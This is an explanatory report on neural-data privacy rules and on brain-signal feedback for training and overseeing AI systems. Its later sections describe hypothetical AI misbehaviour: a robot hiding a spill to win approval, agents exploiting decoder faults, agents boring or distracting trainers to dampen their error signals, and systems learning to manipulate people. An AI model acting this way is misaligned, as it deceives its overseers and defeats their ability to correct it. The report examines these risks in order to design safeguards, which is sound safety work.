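- **Connecticut.** Most of SB 1295 took effect in July 2026. Its definition, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* quotes, includes only the central nervous system. It covers an EEG cap but not a sensor that measures nerve activity in the arm.

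A newer Californian law, AB 1883, forbids employers to use AI-powered surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect their neural data (Hunton, *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law defines these tools broadly, including devices that collect employee data by means other than direct observation by a person.

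Under that wording, the ban could apply to the San Leandro trial, although the trial aims to train robots and not to monitor staff. Nobody has yet tested this reading. An exception for tools that ensure safety might cover a robot that stops when a worker's brain response signals danger. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation.

In the United Kingdom, brain data does not automatically count as "special category" data, the class that gets the strongest protection. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* (2026) reports that this surprised the 20 members of a citizens' jury set up by the country's data protection regulator. The jurors wanted a separate legal category for brain data and an opt-in system. The government can add new types of data to the special category list without a new act of Parliament, but it had not added brain data when the jury's report came out in July 2026.

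Engineers can reduce the privacy risk whatever the law requires. The decoder could run on a device that the trainer owns, send the agent only its estimate of approval or disapproval for each move, and then delete the recording. An employer would then have those estimates but no brain data to search for anything else. But without the recordings, researchers can't refit the decoder when the trainer's responses change, or check afterwards whether it was detecting disapproval or a glance at a dropped block. They could instead keep the recording of the calibration session, with the trainer's consent and a fixed date for deleting it, and discard everything recorded later.

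## Could brain feedback help people oversee more capable AI systems?

In most experiments so far, the trainer could tell at a glance whether the agent had made a mistake. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people want, worry about systems whose work is too long or too difficult to judge so easily. Some hope that brain signals could help.

### The proposals

Robert Long argued in 2021 that brain feedback could help people oversee more capable AI systems. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* credits Long with examining how brain recordings could give AI systems more information for learning human values. Long distinguished this use from two more ambitious ones, making people more intelligent and merging them with machines.

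niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, is more sceptical. In the most direct version that niplav describes, an AI system shows a person possible outcomes, reads from the brain how much the person wants each one, and then looks for ways to bring about the favourites. niplav doubts that the brain stores its ultimate values separately from its plans and habits, in a form that a machine could use. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) has similar doubts. It hopes that inferring what the brain is trying to achieve could reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But many different goals can fit the same data, as with the two trainers who gave identical judgements.

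In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways in which brain technology might help with alignment. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, which does not claim to represent any one participant's view, they came up with six:

- extracting human knowledge from brain recordings
- enhancing human abilities
- studying how people form values
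- combining human and AI thinking
- emulating whole brains in software
- using brain-computer interfaces to create a reward signal

The summary gives two examples of the last approach. One would measure the well-being of a large share of humanity and train AI systems to increase it. In the other, an AI system would describe possible actions and learn from people's live brain responses. Participants thought the approaches with the greatest potential benefits would generally be the slowest and least feasible, and might arrive after the AI systems they were meant to make safe.

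Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the reward proposal a mathematical form. Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, and calls the method "reinforcement learning from human brain". A language model that gives answer $y$ to request $x$ would be trained to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

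Here $r$ is the rating that a model of human preferences predicts, and $B$ is a number derived from brain activity related to value. The last term penalises large departures from the language model's original behaviour. Suppose two answers both have a predicted rating of 0.7, but $B$ is +0.3 for one and −0.3 for the other. With $\alpha = 0.5$, their rewards before the last term are 0.85 and 0.55. As in several of the robot experiments, a second model would have to predict most of the person's reactions. Donoso's paper is theoretical and does not test the method.

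### What could a brain signal add to a rating?

Brain signals could help by providing more feedback per hour. Donoso argues that EEG would add little to the cost of sessions in which people already rate answers. Eye tracking could show which sentence the person was reading at each moment, so a single rating could come with a separate reaction to each part of the answer. This would help most with a long answer that is right except for one sentence.

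niplav objects that this only speeds up what people can already do with a keyboard. If an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI systems, the advantage disappears once the systems become twice as capable. The objection assumes that supervision has to keep pace with capability one for one, which may be too pessimistic, but extra speed certainly doesn't help with a mistake that the person would never notice.

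Brain reactions may also be harder to fake than ratings because they are involuntary. A bored rater can click "good" on everything, but would find it harder to produce a matching brain response. A commenter on the workshop summary suggests that even a crude signal of disgust or fear, collected from several people, might be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI system, and adds that researchers could test this with existing technology. Still, a rater who isn't paying attention may have no reaction to record, and one who wants to mislead the decoder could try imagining something unpleasant while reading a good answer.

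Finally, a rating may not show how unsure the rater was. Donoso suggests using brain signals of confidence to decide how much each rating should count, and signals of novelty to choose which answers to check more closely.

The existing experiments with AI-generated content mostly involve things that people can judge easily, but overseeing a more capable system means finding mistakes that people tend to miss. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system for people who have trouble speaking or typing. It estimates a user's satisfaction from EEG and uses the estimate to steer an image generator. The experiments found that EEG could predict satisfaction, but people already know whether they like a picture, just as they know whether a film review in Harada and Oseki's experiment is positive.

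### Does the brain notice errors that the person misses?

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) investigated this with 27 people. Each participant looked at a picture for six seconds, read a one-sentence description of it one word at a time, and then pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. An AI model had written the 120 descriptions, and half contained a hallucination, a detail that did not fit the picture. Participants judged about 84% of the sentences correctly.

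The researchers then trained decoders to classify single words from the EEG. One standard classifier had the following AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Comparison | Tested on the same person | Tested on a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed errors and correct words | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Missed errors and correct words | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Noticed errors and missed errors | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The decoder detected errors very well when the reader had noticed them and not at all when the reader had missed them, as expected if the brain signal contains no knowledge that the person lacks.

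But the last row is strange, because if missed errors look just like correct words in the EEG, the decoder should distinguish them from noticed errors about as well as it distinguishes correct words from noticed errors. It didn't, probably because there were too few missed errors to train it on. The detection rates that Zhu and colleagues report imply that each person missed only about seven of the 60 errors. A better test would train the decoder on noticed errors and correct words, then apply it to the missed errors.

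Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers may have registered the conflict in missed errors without becoming aware of it. In the averaged EEG, the response to missed errors about 400 milliseconds after a word appeared did not differ significantly from the response to noticed errors. However, it did not differ significantly from the response to correct words either.

People may also feel less doubt about the errors of more capable systems, which would leave brain feedback with less to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a standard human-feedback method, then paid people to check their work, allowing three minutes for an answer about a long text or ten minutes for a program. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. Where the models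 were wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answers more often after training, by 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in programming.

Evaluators were often confident in these mistaken judgements. Wen and colleagues warn against taking the confidence figures literally, because their payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure". Some evaluators may have had doubts they didn't report, and the study didn't record brain activity that might have revealed them. But if people sincerely believe a wrong answer, weighting their ratings by a brain signal of confidence would give the mistaken ratings more influence.

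### A robot that hides a spill

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) imagines an office-cleaning robot that covers up messes instead of cleaning them. Suppose such a robot finds a puddle of coffee while its trainer is out of the room. A clean floor is worth 10 points to the trainer, and every minute of the robot's time costs 1. Mopping takes three minutes, and dragging a rug over the puddle takes one. When the trainer returns, they know how long the robot worked and are 90% sure that a floor with no visible puddle is clean:

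| The robot's choice | Actual worth | What the trainer sees | Apparent worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop up the puddle | 10 − 3 = 7 | A dry floor | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |
| Cover it with the rug | 0 − 1 = −1 | A floor that looks dry | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | A puddle | 0 |

If the robot learns from the trainer's reaction to the result, it will learn to hide the mess under the rug. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this "deceptive inflation" and proves that training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened can lead to it. In one of the paper's examples, a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation.

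If the trainer watches the robot drag the rug over the puddle, an error response would probably expose the trick, but so would a button press. *Parenting* (2019) relies on this kind of supervision in a simulated garden, where an agent can step in a bucket of water to make every plant look watered. A human "parent" comparing clips of the agent should never prefer one that shows it doing this.

No brain signal can reveal the trick if the trainer returns to a floor that looks the same either way, because their brain can respond only to what they see and believe. A better scanner wouldn't help, and neither would looking for a special brain response to deception. In two experiments by Grèzes and colleagues, described in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, activity in the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in emotion, increased only when participants detected the deception.

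The trainer might notice that the rug has moved and feel briefly surprised or doubtful. A decoder could flag this reaction, but the trainer might react the same way if the robot had moved the rug for a good reason. If the moved rug lowers the trainer's confidence that the floor is clean to below 70%, covering the puddle would seem worth less to the robot than mopping it.

The robot's movements could also reveal that it is being deceptive. *How to Trick Your Opponent* describes an fMRI study in which people judged whether actors were trying to deceive them about the weight of a box. Several brain regions were involved, and the researchers linked some of them to movements that didn't match what people expected. But the observers had to see the movement, and people may be worse at spotting such clues in a robot.

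If the trainer lifts the rug the next day and discovers what the robot did, they will probably have a strong error response. The software would then have to attribute that response to what the robot did a day earlier, not to what it is doing now.

### Learning to please the decoder

Hiding the spill works even if the decoder is perfect, because the trainer approves of what they see. An agent can also exploit the decoder's errors to earn a high reward while the trainer disapproves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how language models also often exploit flaws in a reward function learned from human feedback, producing text that scores very highly but that people rate badly.

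Training makes the decoder's rare errors much more important. Suppose one behaviour in 1,000 causes the decoder to report strong approval whatever the trainer thinks. Researchers who test 100 random behaviours have about a 10% chance of finding the fault, while an agent that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. Once the agent finds it, the high reward will teach it to repeat that behaviour.

An agent could learn to weaken its trainer's error responses without knowing anything about brains. These responses shrink when people are bored or mentally overloaded, so an agent that loses points for every detected error could learn to bore or distract its trainer. It could also learn to make its mistakes gradually, so that no single moment produces a clear response. In the live experiments, agents had little chance to discover such tricks because most had only a few possible moves and a few minutes to practise.

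### Could the system influence the trainer?

An AI system that receives brain signals could also use them to learn how to change someone's mind. A commenter in the forum discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* objects to giving an unaligned system any access to a person's neural state. niplav worries most about devices that can also stimulate the brain, because a system might use them to take control of the person. niplav sees a smaller risk with devices that only read signals, which is that the system will learn about human psychology more quickly.

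That smaller risk could still matter because continuous brain feedback could show the system which sentence made a person more receptive, while a rating at the end of a conversation gives it only one result to learn from. The workshop's idea of testing people's responses to hypothetical actions would train a system both to find actions people like and to describe actions so that people like them.

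### Review, flags and retraining

The simplest safeguard is to combine brain feedback with explicit review, as Donoso intends. Review can correct the decoder's errors in reading the trainer's reactions, but it won't uncover the spill if the reviewer sees the same dry-looking floor. Somebody has to lift the rug, or the robot needs a moisture sensor that it can't tamper with. Lang and colleagues also tested software that accounts for what the person can't see. It improved results in small experiments, but it needed information about what the person believed, and the experiments did not use brain signals.

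Another option is to use the brain signal only to flag work for a second look, not as part of the reward. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and the trainer notices 30 of the errors. If the decoder flags 80% of the noticed errors and 20% of everything else, it flags 218 answers, including 28 of the wrong ones. That is about two and a half times the 11 or so errors that reviewing 218 random answers would find. But the trainer never noticed 16 of the 22 errors left unflagged. And if the trainer can press a button for each error they notice, the decoder adds only the errors they wouldn't have reported.

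Flagging doesn't entirely remove the incentive to fool the decoder. If reviewers check only flagged answers and the system loses points for every error they find, it still benefits from errors that raise no flag. Reviewers would therefore also need to check a random sample of the unflagged answers.

This safeguard has only been partly tested. Zhu and colleagues showed that a decoder can detect from recordings when a person has noticed an error, but they left live warnings to future work. The drilling robot with a human supervisor was a working system of this kind, but its decoder was poor. Neither experiment involved an AI system that had learned to avoid the flags.

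The third safeguard is to retrain the decoder as the agent changes. Researchers have tested decoders that adapt to new people, with mixed results, but not with an agent that exploits the decoder's errors. Retraining also needs new labels. If these come from the trainer's ratings, the decoder will learn to classify the hidden spill as approved too. If they come from mistakes that researchers stage, the decoder will learn to detect only the tricks that researchers have already thought of.

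Researchers could at least watch for exploitation by keeping a second decoder that isn't used in training, preferably one that uses a different kind of signal. If the agent's score keeps rising on the first decoder but not on the second, the agent has probably found a fault in the first. Both scores would rise if the robot had learned to hide spills from the trainer, so researchers would also have to check for hidden spills occasionally.
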